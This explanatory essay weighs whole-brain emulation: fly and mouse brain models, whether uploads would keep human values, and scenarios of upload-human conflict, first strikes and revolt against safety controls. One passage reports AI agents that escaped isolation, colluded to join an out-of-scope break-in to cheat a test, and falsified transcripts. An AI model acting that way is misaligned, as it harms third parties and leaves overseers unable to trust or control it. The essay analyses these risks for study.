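Shiu and colleagues give 91% as their overall result. They tested 164 of the model's predictions in real flies, and 91% held.

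The 95% probably comes from one part of that work, in which the team switched on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted the base of its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 did. Of the other 95, which it predicted would not, 91 didn't. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%.

Most of those predictions were easy to get right, because only 14 of the 106 types caused the movement. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's main achievement was finding 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Excluding this experiment, its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

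Those are good results for a model with one adjustable number. But they measure whether activating or silencing particular neurons affects a particular response, mostly in feeding and grooming, rather than how well the model reproduces a fly's behaviour. The team also obtained them before the model had a body.

### Fly brains in video games

In September 2026, hobbyists began connecting a different fly brain to video games. They used the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Janelia produced with help from Google. Their demonstrations followed the release of version 1.0 of the connectome. A year earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues had listed a male connectome with about 166,000 neurons as released.

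This map includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacks. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* explains that researchers can use it to trace connections from a fly's eyes, ears and sense of smell to its motor outputs. In principle, a simulation could now work out the leg movements itself.

Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two of the projects. In one, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulated sensory neurons, and the developer's software converted the brain's activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the software stimulated two dopamine cells, which was meant to teach the fly to avoid damage. In the other, a fly brain controlled Super Mario 64, and Mario jumped and kept running into walls. Someone else put a fly brain in Minecraft, and in another demonstration one played Beat Saber, where players slice blocks in time to music.

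The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, enjoyed the demonstrations but insisted that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensing to moving. The creator of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it had learned one song and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it played well. As with the digital sphinx, this training could account for the skill, and the fly's wiring might contribute very little.

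Mineault also has a more basic objection, which is that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or how the receiving neuron responds. Modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them to data. He regards a full sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem, though he thinks some of the current tinkering may lead to real science.

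The Doom project shows how much is still missing from brain emulation. Stimulating dopamine cells can teach a model only if its synapses change as a result, and the developer would have to supply the rules for those changes.

### The mouse

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain next, by about March 2028. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that the company is collecting wiring data and recordings of neural activity for this. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, about 560 times as many as the fly model.

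A lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent emulation of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of one needs one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest AI chips of 2025.

The data is much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have corrected only a small fraction of the reconstruction. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The American programme mentioned earlier hopes to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, the year of Eon's deadline. Eon would therefore have to map the rest itself, trace and correct the neurons, and find out how they behave.

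A less demanding version of the plan would use statistical rules to fill in unmapped connections, as researchers have already done in detailed models of patches of mouse cortex. Eon could extend that method to 70 million neurons by 2028 and have a running simulation of a typical mouse brain. Much of it would be guesswork, and its behaviour might again come mostly from a well-trained virtual body.

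### From flies to people

A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the fly's brain may also be unusually easy to emulate. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is very similar to another's and that its wiring largely determines what its circuits do, whereas in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. A method that works for a fly's feeding reflex could therefore fail on the parts of a human brain that store what a person knows.

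None of the whole-brain models described here learns from experience as the animal does, so they are frozen emulations at best. Even a larval zebrafish gets used to a repeated stimulus, and a fly remembers being rejected by a mate.

No one has reproduced an individual animal either. The FlyWire connectome came from one particular fly, but Shiu and his colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same electrical properties and tested its predictions on other flies. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, their model is therefore an attempt to emulate a generic fly.

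Flies would be good for testing whether an emulation can preserve some of an individual's character, because even genetically identical flies differ in their lasting habits. Some tend to turn left and others right, and the preference persists for days. A researcher could record a fly's habits, map its brain, and check whether the model turned the same way. A match across many flies would be the first good evidence that emulations can preserve individual traits, though a turning preference is much simpler than a person's values.

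## Would an emulated person be more trustworthy than a machine built from scratch?

Matching a person's honesty is much harder than matching a fly's preference for turning left. If researchers overcome the technical obstacles and upload a kind, sensible woman, she should be safer than a machine that engineers designed, provided her values carry over. She might not be safer if the copy is inaccurate, or if an accurate copy changes once it starts running. Even a copy that stayed accurate would still be a human, with powers no human has ever had.

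### How a bad copy could resemble a drugged person

The sceptical memo that expects uploads to arrive too late also doubts that they would be reliable. Its author thinks the brain's fast signalling is fairly robust, because people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. The update rules look more delicate, because chemical changes that leave most of the brain's wiring alone can still affect how people think and feel. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, make it harder to form memories, and so does losing sleep, partly by disrupting the production of proteins. The memo also reports that changing a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, affects cognitive style.

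An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be permanently in a similar condition. If the modellers copied the wiring perfectly but made fear memories fade a little too slowly, the upload would still do well in an interview on her first morning, because her old memories and manner of speaking come from the wiring. But every fright would stay with her longer than it should, and after some months she might be noticeably more suspicious than the original woman. According to the memo, errors like this would probably produce someone recognisably similar to the original but with different learning, moods and personality. In a worse case, the upload would be in effect drunk or insane.

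The drug evidence shows that personality depends on chemistry that a scan could miss, but not that any error makes a person dangerous. Millions of people take SSRIs and remain as honest as they were before. However, a living brain partly compensates for a drug, and the patient can usually stop taking it. An emulation has only the compensating mechanisms that its modellers included. Wrong rules might also push it into states that no biological brain can enter, where experience with patients would be no guide.

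Modellers will struggle to get the rules of plasticity right because they can't watch synapses change for long. The microscopes that resolve every synapse need dead tissue, so they show each synapse only once. Existing equations for plasticity reproduce what happens when researchers stimulate neurons in certain standard ways, but nobody knows whether they hold during ordinary brain activity. People also carry different versions of proteins such as COMT, so one standard set of rules would probably be slightly wrong for most uploads.

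### Filling the gaps with machine learning

When modellers can't measure a mechanism, they can train a neural network to take its place, as they already do for insects. Lappalainen and colleagues set parameters in their model of the fly's visual system, which Eon borrowed, by training the model to perform a task. The gaps in measurement would be far larger for a human brain.

The essay that opposes emulation research argues that every gap filled this way weakens the reason for trusting the result. Training needs a score, and ability is much easier to score than humanity. An engineer can count how many words an emulation remembers from a list, but it is harder to tell whether it feels guilty about the same things as the original, for the same reasons and to the same degree. Many mechanisms could produce a good memory score, and most would differ from the human one. The essay describes a hypothetical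 emulation that behaves just like a person for thirty seconds at a time but gradually becomes more alien as its artificial learning rules change it. It might remain competent throughout, so its makers would see little reason to worry.

Training the network to imitate recorded human behaviour would help, but the imitation is dependable only in situations like the recorded ones, as with the language model trained on a diary.

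How much this matters depends on which parts of the brain the modellers had to fill in. Using a neural network to imitate how the eye adapts to bright light wouldn't put the emulated person's conscience at risk. Filling in the hypothalamus and its neighbours would be riskier, since Byrnes traces people's innate drives to them. Gaps are likely there because these regions are deep in the brain and rely heavily on slow chemical signals. At the 2019 Carboncopies workshop that Wiley summarised, Tallinn warned of an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. An emulation with a well-copied cortex but improvised drives could well fit that description.

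### What an upload might do to herself

An upload who starts as an accurate copy of a person may not stay one, because she could edit her own mind. She would have good reasons to try, such as curing depression or learning faster. But she would be judging each edit with the mind it had changed. If she made herself less prone to guilt, for example, she would also be less likely to feel guilty about that edit.

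Small risks add up over many edits. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance (an invented number) of damaging something she values without her noticing. After seventy edits, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%.

A natural safeguard is to keep an unedited copy, ask her to approve every change, and restore the earlier version if she objects. This isn't possible for a biological person taking a new medication. It should work well for modest edits but less well for enhancement, because the unedited copy would have to judge someone more intelligent than she is, who might be able to persuade her to approve. The memo's author points out that minor chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Its side effects would probably be harder to understand in a copied brain than in a system whose structure engineers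 had chosen.

Isolation could change even an upload who never edited her own mind. The essay raises this concern about a person who is extremely powerful and cut off from humanity. If she ran at five times human speed, a ten-minute call with her sister would feel like fifty minutes to her, with long gaps between the words. She could slow down for the evening, but she would lose the speed that made her useful. Other uploads could keep her company, but copies of her would be poor at noticing when her opinions had become strange.

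Her copies would also grow less alike over time. *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post about how a society should treat uploads, suggests that copies could merge again even after months apart, but no one has shown how. Two copies who had lived different lives would have changed many of the same synapses in different ways, and there is no obvious rule for combining those changes.

### A perfect copy of an imperfect person

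*3. Uploading* mainly argues that having human values does not guarantee being aligned with them. This applies even if the copying is flawless and nothing drifts. People invented locks and the police because they are not reliably aligned with each other. Stalin had human desires, but they did little to help the citizens of Russia. Wanting things for yourself is different from wanting other people to get what they want, which is unusual enough in humans that we call it love.

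By the post's standard, an aligned agent has no selfish desires and values its own survival only as a means of helping others. Even very good parents fall short of that. Ordinary humans are therefore unsuited to superhuman abilities, and uploads would be a danger to each other and to everyone else. An upload who had greatly increased her intelligence would still be at the mercy of a ruthless one who had increased his further, and torture and thought policing would work better on software minds.

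The post argues that unlimited virtual palaces would not make virtual dictators harmless, because dictators also want admiration, security and control over how other people live. They rarely retire, since they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

As a remedy, the author proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. This reverses the usual case for emulation, because someone would have to solve the alignment problem before uploading was safe. The author thinks uploading people without such an AI in place would be more dangerous than developing AI alone.

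The post is persuasive about enhanced uploads but less so about ordinary ones. People live fairly safely alongside others who are far from saints because no single person is much more capable than the rest, and because courts, colleagues and elections restrain the ambitious. An upload of normal intelligence running at five times human speed, on 20,000 chips that a laboratory can switch off, is still subject to those restraints. One of the post's readers proposed also using full access to the upload's brain to edit and monitor her, hoping to make her far better aligned than a relatively unfamiliar neural network could be. The reader admitted that this meant enslaving and experimenting on someone, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Editors would also need to understand her brain well enough to change some of her values without damaging the humane ones.

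### Does power corrupt?

The argument about perfect copies assumes that power brings out the worst in people. Psychologists have tested this many times, with mixed results.

The broadest evidence comes from *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), which combined 132 samples from 95 articles. It found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved more ethically. The link between power and unethical behaviour could arise because power changes people, or because people who are willing to cheat are better at gaining power.

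Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tried to separate these explanations in five studies with 1,366 participants. In the first, 204 students filled in a questionnaire about dominance, the tendency to get one's way by force of personality. They then rolled a die twice in private and reported the total, which determined how many raffle tickets they received. More dominant students tended to report higher totals (r = 0.255). Dominance accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in reported totals, but its link with cheating may be stronger, because luck also affected the totals.

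In the second study, 179 employed adults rolled a virtual die that the researchers had fixed to total 12. Those who claimed a total of 14 or more qualified for some better-paid work, and 35% did so. People with powerful jobs cheated more often and were somewhat more dominant (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations). When the researchers took dominance into account, the effect of power was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate fell only from 0.36 to 0.30, so dominance explained little of the link between power and cheating in this sample.

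Random assignment gives a cleaner test. In two further studies, Kim and Guinote randomly gave some participants power, and different kinds of power had inconsistent effects. *When those who know do share* describes five experiments with 1,305 people, including two large replications, in which randomly assigned power did not make people keep useful information from their group.

There is also evidence that power strengthens a person's existing inclinations. According to a summary by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Lamprinakos and colleagues found in 2024 that power reduced cheating among people whose initial thoughts about cheating were unfavourable. This would fit with *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples and almost 270,000 people, which found that power goes with greater attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. Someone with fewer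 inhibitions might be greedier or more generous, depending on their existing inclinations.

Being watched also seems to affect how powerful people behave. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined experiments that made people feel powerful and then gave them a chance to help others. These people were more helpful when others could see what they did (an effect of 0.75 standard deviations) and apparently less helpful when nobody could (−0.37, with a margin of error that just includes zero). These figures may be unreliable because they come from only 10 and 13 results, and the study's data table contains many negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, which can't be right.

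The experiments are somewhat encouraging for uploads. If much of the trouble comes from the kind of person who seeks power, a laboratory can avoid it by choosing someone who doesn't. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the candidates will all be people who volunteered for a destructive scan to become fast, copyable minds, and some will have done so to gain power.

The experiments also involve very little power. A student who controls a partner's task for an hour while a researcher watches has almost nothing in common with an upload who could outthink her supervisors for years. None of the participants could make their position permanent. Some rulers in history could, and their record is dreadful, but most of them fought for power, so they are a poor guide to how a reluctant volunteer would behave. The evidence doesn't show whether a carefully chosen person would stay decent with an upload's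 powers, and it would be reckless to assume they would.

### The case for an engineered mind

Supporters of AI built from scratch can argue that an upload is harder to understand. The upload's makers would inherit a brain shaped by evolution, with no plan of how it works. They could read the strength of every synapse but would rarely know what it meant. Developers of language models can't fully explain their systems either, but the memo's author thinks they already see much more of what happens inside them and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them than anyone could put into an upload.

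Developers can also change a model's training if it behaves badly, run the training again and compare the results, whereas nobody can redo the upbringing that shaped an upload. Tests on a model take much less computing power, since the chips that run one upload could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Developers can try to build a model with narrow abilities and predictable habits, limits that a human brain doesn't have.

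Language models have also learned a great deal about human morality from what people have written. They can usually explain why an action would be wrong and who would object. Whether they can be trusted depends on whether that knowledge controls what they do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test and because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road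 ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

These agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was not intended for public use, so it would be harsh to judge AI in general by this incident. But it shows that a machine can recognise an action as wrong and still do it, which is what critics fear from a corrupted upload. Wanting to help one's peers is a very human motive, and a thousand copies of one person might feel it more strongly than a thousand strangers would.

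The investigation gives mixed evidence about how easy engineered minds are to inspect. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, so they know that the agents recognised the problem. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that had rewarded it. No psychologist could trace a person's dishonesty to its origins that precisely. But agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. METR, the research organisation that employs two of the investigators, has since called for deeper inquiries into such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants to know whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Developers can retrain a model whenever they like, but they can't yet reliably predict the effects.

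Engineered minds have an advantage in tools, which are improving because AI companies need them. An upload's advantage would be a conscience like ours, if the copy was good enough, and anyone choosing between the two would want evidence that it was.

### Checking an upload before giving her power

The first checks would be fairly easy. Before the scan, researchers could record the volunteer's brain activity and habits, then see whether the upload matched recordings the modellers had not used. Her family could talk to the upload. Testers could also simulate drugs and sleep loss. If the model's update rules are right, a simulated benzodiazepine should impair the upload's memory about as much as the real drug impaired the volunteer's, and a simulated sleepless night should make the upload worse at retaining what it had just learned. A model merely tuned to behave normally would probably fail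 these tests.

Researchers would have to start with animals. They could teach an emulated mouse new tasks over its simulated lifetime and compare it with living mice from the same litter. This would test the rules for learning far better than any snapshot, though experiments on mice can't reveal much about integrity.

Shulman's staged situations could test her integrity by giving her chances to gain from betraying someone. If she behaves well in all of n independent trials, her failure rate in such trials is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts a day for her, it takes 4.8 hours at five times human speed, and at the memo's $40,000 an hour the series would cost about $580 million.

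The trials would be informative only if she believed the situations were real. Zhu and colleagues found hints that people with power are kinder when others can see them, and an upload would have good reason to suspect she was being watched. Resetting her would erase her memory of earlier tests but not her general knowledge of how laboratories treat uploads.

Long-term behaviour is much harder to check, because small errors in the update rules compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an emulation makes one class of synapse 0.1% stronger each day than it should, and nothing corrects the error. After a week those synapses are 0.7% too strong, which no test of behaviour is likely to detect. After a year they are 44% too strong, and after five years they are more than six times as strong as they should be. An upload running at five times human speed would reach that point within one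 calendar year.

Only long trials would reveal such a fault. Running her through one year of experience takes 73 days and costs about $70 million. Ten such runs would cost more than the 3,000 short scenarios. Even if all ten went well, the true chance of her going wrong within a year could still be as high as 26%.

Even then, the testers would have nothing to compare her with, because the scan destroyed her brain and nobody knows what she would have been like ten years later. Recordings of the original can be used to check only short-term predictions. Healthy people change their opinions and sometimes their characters over a decade. If an upload became colder, her makers would have to decide whether the software was at fault or she had learned from an unusual life. They could start several copies in very different circumstances and look for changes they all shared, which would point to a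 faulty model. But all the copies would also know they were uploads, and that knowledge alone might cause a shared change.

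## Would uploads and biological humans come into conflict?

Decent people can go to war with each other. They have fought over land and wages, to escape slavery, and because each side feared that the other would strike first. Uploads could have all of these motives. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that he expects uploads to keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, even desires that no longer serve any purpose. Whether those desires led to violence would depend largely on uploads' circumstances.

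### Whether computing power is easy to steal

Uploads would need processing time as much as biological people need food. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) suggests that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

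Theft matters so much because the attackers could enlarge their force by running copies of themselves on stolen computers. Malicious software might first erase the uploads on a machine without damaging it. A conventional invader, by contrast, has to feed an army and hold down a hostile population. A group that controlled 1% of the world's computers and doubled its holdings every week would control all of them in less than seven weeks.

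One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won, even uploads who only wanted to be left alone would have a reason to attack, because they could not protect themselves any other way. Sensible precautions, such as probing a rival's network for weaknesses, would also look like preparations for war. Biological humans would be involved from the start, since they would own most of the computers.

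If defenders usually won, the police could handle theft, and uploads who wanted more processing time would have to rent or buy it. That would give them a reason to stay on good terms with the computers' owners.

The evidence on which world we live in is mixed. The Hugging Face break-in shows that software can already successfully attack a well-known technology company. But AI can also find and repair security flaws, and one break-in is weak evidence about the long-term balance. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion from the Orion's Arm Universe Project, a shared science-fiction setting, says that a capable AI not based on the brain would probably find uploads easy to hack or enslave. Most forecasts have AGI arriving before emulation, so uploads might be more likely to suffer such attacks than to launch them.

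Whether researchers should work openly also depends on whether the computers that run uploads can be kept secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg think open technology would be safer, because secrecy could leave one group with the only uploads and give its rivals reason to panic. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publishing the technology might give every attacker the means to do harm. They tentatively favour open research and free software, because some arguments suggest that security is achievable. Openness also has a drawback unrelated to war, since it would give AI developers the partial results that critics of emulation research want to keep from them.

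### Why slow computers might make uploads safer

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. For example, by the sceptical memo's estimates, at 20,000 chips per upload, the world's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads, and only if nobody used the chips for anything else. Two thousand people thinking at five times human speed could do a great deal of research, but they could hardly conquer the world.

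If the neuroscience needed for uploading took so long that computing capacity grew a thousandfold in the meantime, there could be two million uploads almost immediately. Sandberg's simulated histories commonly include both gradual starts, limited by hardware, and sudden starts, delayed by neuroscience. A sudden start would give society much less time to adjust.

Faster computers would also leave less time for diplomacy. A month of negotiations with biological humans would feel like 83 years to an upload running at a thousand times human speed. At five times human speed, it would feel like five months, which would be tedious but bearable.

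The paper suggests, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more uploads would then exist at the start. Presumably a larger and more varied population would make it harder for one copy clan to dominate. But if the first human connectome costs around $100 billion, as Schons estimates, few people will be scanned in advance, and the first uploads may all be copies of one or two people.

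### Why copies might die for each other

Shulman's 2010 paper is mainly about how competition would affect such clans. He expects competition to produce "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Shulman gives several reasons why someone might accept being deleted. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same individual. An upload who agreed might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy made the night before carried on. Another upload might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies survived to continue her life's projects.

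Even a selfish upload might encourage this loyalty. Suppose she makes two copies of herself and cares equally about both. She is most likely to get what she wants if the copies care equally about each other, so she has a reason to train them that way.

Competition would then favour the groups with the most self-sacrificing members. As long as an upload earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy. The extra workers push wages down and hardware prices up until wages barely cover the rent. A small productivity advantage then lets one group outbid the others for the hardware they need to exist. Groups that can delete tired workers and replace them with fresh copies have such an advantage, so Shulman expects them to make up most of the upload population in an unregulated market.

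A government could ban the practice. But if a more permissive country's economy doubled every few weeks, that country might soon be strong enough to disarm everyone else.

### The sums behind a first strike

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population.

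The difference can be put as a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the other side will attack if you wait. Let v be the value of your position after striking first, as a fraction of the value of lasting peace. Being attacked is worth nothing, so striking is better than waiting if

v > 1 − q

A self-interested individual has a 10% chance of surviving her own side's attack, so her v is 0.1 and she should support a strike only if she thinks the other side is more than 90% likely to attack. A superorganism cares about the group, which can replace its dead. Growing back from 10% of its former size takes about 3.3 doublings, or less than seven weeks if the population doubles every two weeks. If the superorganism regards that delay as a loss of only 5% (an invented number), v is 0.95, and it should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 5% likely. Its opponents can make the same calculation,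 which would give them good reason to expect an attack, so even people who were afraid to die might decide to strike first.

The example depends on very fast growth, which many economists would doubt. In a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan called one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that uploads would make the world economy double every month. He argued that faster growth meets more and more obstacles, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, both of which made growth much faster. Caplan predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth would side with him, though he had not surveyed them. At a more familiar growth rate of 3% a year, recovering from a 90% loss would take almost 80 years, so a superorganism would have to be very patient to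 consider the loss minor.

Some of the advantage comes from backups, which uploads could have without being especially loyal. If a self-interested upload had a saved copy somewhere safe and trusted someone to run it, she would have less to fear from retaliation. So uploads might be more willing to fight even if superorganisms never developed.

### Whether loyalty would hold among millions of copies

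In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that loyalty would not spread nearly that far. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. A family or a firm shares more values than a nation does. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, because they may have different information or different ideas about what to do.

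He also doubts that a mind's values can be kept fixed while the rest of it learns. If a clan relies on short-lived copies of one master version, its workers can't specialise much, because it may be impossible to merge what they learn back into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be far worse at each job than a specialist. Letting the copies specialise would solve this, but their values might then drift apart.

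Hanson thinks uploads could get most of the benefits more cheaply through property, contracts and trade. Before a copy was made, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. He accepts that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than ours, because copies trained for the same job would find it easier to work together, but he sees no reason to expect them to grow large enough to rule the world.

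This is a good reply about the economy, but it is less reassuring about war. Hanson himself says that the gains from coordination can be especially large in war, and an army can put up with soldiers who aren't very inventive. But an enemy who found out how to deceive or frighten one soldier in an army of copies could do it to all of them.

Hanson's reply also depends on someone enforcing the contracts. If hackers can seize any computer, a contract for computer time is worth little, and uploads would have more reason to rely on copies they could trust. Poor computer security would therefore make the superorganisms that Shulman describes more likely and give them more to steal.

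### Hanson's economy of uploads

In a summary of his book The Age of Em for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of the few hundred humans best suited to the work. They would typically run at a thousand times human speed and earn wages that barely cover the cost of existing. Many would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. The rest would work for what feels to them like perhaps a century, then retire to a slower speed.

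Uploads in this world take over almost every kind of human work. They live in a few dense cities that are probably toxic to ordinary humans, according to the abstract of Hanson's chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014). Humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the upload economy.

Uploads have plenty to quarrel about, but mostly with each other. Their long lives make them more unequal in wealth than people are today, and they identify more with their teams than with their individual personalities. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, mentions conflict between cities, between fast and slow uploads, and between rich and poor clans. A war among uploads could still be disastrous for humans, whose income would depend on the cities being fought over.

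Hanson hopes humans will live like retirees in the new world. He thinks uploads may be reluctant to rob or exterminate them if both groups depend on the same legal, financial and political systems and many uploads still have personal ties to humans. For example, an upload who plans to live on her savings would have reason to worry if the courts let someone seize biological people's savings, because hers might be seized too.

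Earlier transitions are less comforting. The Age of Em points out that people who adopted farming or industry quickly displaced and dominated those who kept to older ways of life, and that industrial society has displaced almost all foragers. Hanson would have to answer that foragers did not own the farms and factories. Caplan makes a similar point in an earlier Econlib (2016) post, where he objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised. He thinks it would be strange to call foragers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. That comparison holds only as long as someone enforces their ownership.

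Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a post from the magazine's former blog network, considers Hanson too optimistic. It argues that very intelligent uploads should be able to find a way to take all of humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless the uploads gave them welfare. The post doesn't explain how uploads would take the income. They might not need to break the law, since a government they controlled could take it through taxes or inflation.

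The post also mentions humans without investments, whom Hanson's picture of comfortable retirement leaves out. They would have nothing to live on once uploads had taken their jobs, even if nobody attacked them. They would have good reason to resist before it was too late, so humans might well be the first to turn violent. Taxing uploads, as Hanson suggests, could prevent this as long as the money reached people who owned nothing.

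### A small risk repeated many times

Caplan's most troubling objection, also on Econlib, is that the risk of uploads seizing humanity's wealth would build up quickly, because uploads in Hanson's world live through many generations in one human year. He calculated that even a 0.5% chance per generation would come to around 40% per human year.

Caplan's figure of 40% requires about 100 generations in a year if the risk is 0.5% per generation, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰² is about 40%. At Hanson's typical speed, a calendar year contains a thousand years of experience, or 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives a risk of about 18%. That is less than half of Caplan's figure but still terrible. At the memo's expected speed of five times human, fifty calendar years contain only ten generations, and the total risk is about 5%.

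The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation. Property laws that had already lasted for centuries might be safer than new ones, because more people would have made plans that depended on them. Or each generation might care less about humans than the last. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a biological friend's ten-second delay in answering a question would feel like nearly three hours. Uploads would struggle to keep up the personal ties that Hanson is counting on, except perhaps for the slower retirees.

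Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that calling something a reasonable hope was very different from telling people not to worry. He expects the age of uploads to last a year or two and says he can predict little about what would follow, so his forecast of a peaceful retirement for humans covers only that short period.

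### Crowded cities as targets

A Scientific American post points out that if nearly all uploads lived in a few huge cities, a few large bombs could kill almost everyone. It suggests that this danger might outweigh whatever uploads did to reduce other threats to civilisation.

Hanson told Gizmodo he expects the crowding because uploads near each other can meet in virtual offices without moving their hardware. Distance matters more to faster minds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a computer 100 kilometres away takes a thousandth of a second. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like a second, long enough to make conversation awkward. An upload running at five times human speed would notice a delay of less than a second between London and Sydney. She could live almost anywhere with electricity and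 cooling, so the first uploads might not need cities.

Backups stored elsewhere would survive, but running them would require new hardware and someone willing to do it. If only biological humans were left, and they had just won a war, they might not be willing.

These cities could make war more likely or less likely. Humans with nuclear weapons could threaten the entire upload population, which might deter uploads from trying to take human property. But the threat would also give uploads a strong reason to disarm the humans first, and humans who expected this would have a reason to use their weapons before they lost them. Spreading the uploads out would weaken both sides' reasons to strike first, because neither could hope to win with a single strike.

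### Uploads with a reason to rebel

In the scenarios so far, uploads fight for resources or because they fear an attack. Mistreatment would give them another reason to fight. If a company owned an upload, forced her to work and could delete her whenever it liked, she would have the same reasons to rebel as any enslaved person.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers how such problems should affect policy. Sandberg generally advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulation could plausibly have a mind and moral rights. The law might not recognise either. A Gizmodo article that quotes him describes an upload whom the law treats as a non-person and whom others could edit destructively. The article also raises the question of whether an upload would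 have a right to live in real time. If an owner slowed an upload down a thousandfold, a year would feel to the upload like less than nine hours, and its family would seem to grow old within a few weeks.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional upload called Emma to show how cruel a careful safety programme could be. In their story, governments ban the most advanced AI after a series of disasters, and by 2080 a company called OpenMind is trying to emulate a human brain instead. It builds Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Her thoughts begin to resemble dreaming or psychosis only after several million years' worth of brain processing, and they take about another million to become coherent. The company then places her in virtual environments without telling her, to test how she behaves.

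The story includes confinement, surveillance and changes to Emma's goals, all common in proposals for making AI safe. Bradley and Saad use it to raise ten ethical challenges, each based on a wrong that developers could easily commit, such as deceiving her or making her suffer. They argue for a strong presumption against creating such beings until someone has solved these problems. They do not claim that a typical upload would suffer all ten wrongs, or that ethical alignment is impossible.

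Their argument is moral and doesn't depend on whether Emma would fight back, but each of these wrongs would also give her a motive to. Safety measures could therefore make a revolt less likely to succeed while making uploads more eager to attempt one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-treated uploads have a 5% chance of trying to revolt and a 10% chance of succeeding if they try, for a total risk of 0.5%. Harsh controls cut the chance of success to 1% but raise the chance of an attempt to 40%, so the total risk only falls to 0.4%. If the controls later fail and the chance of success returns to 10%, the total risk rises to 4%, eight times the original risk.

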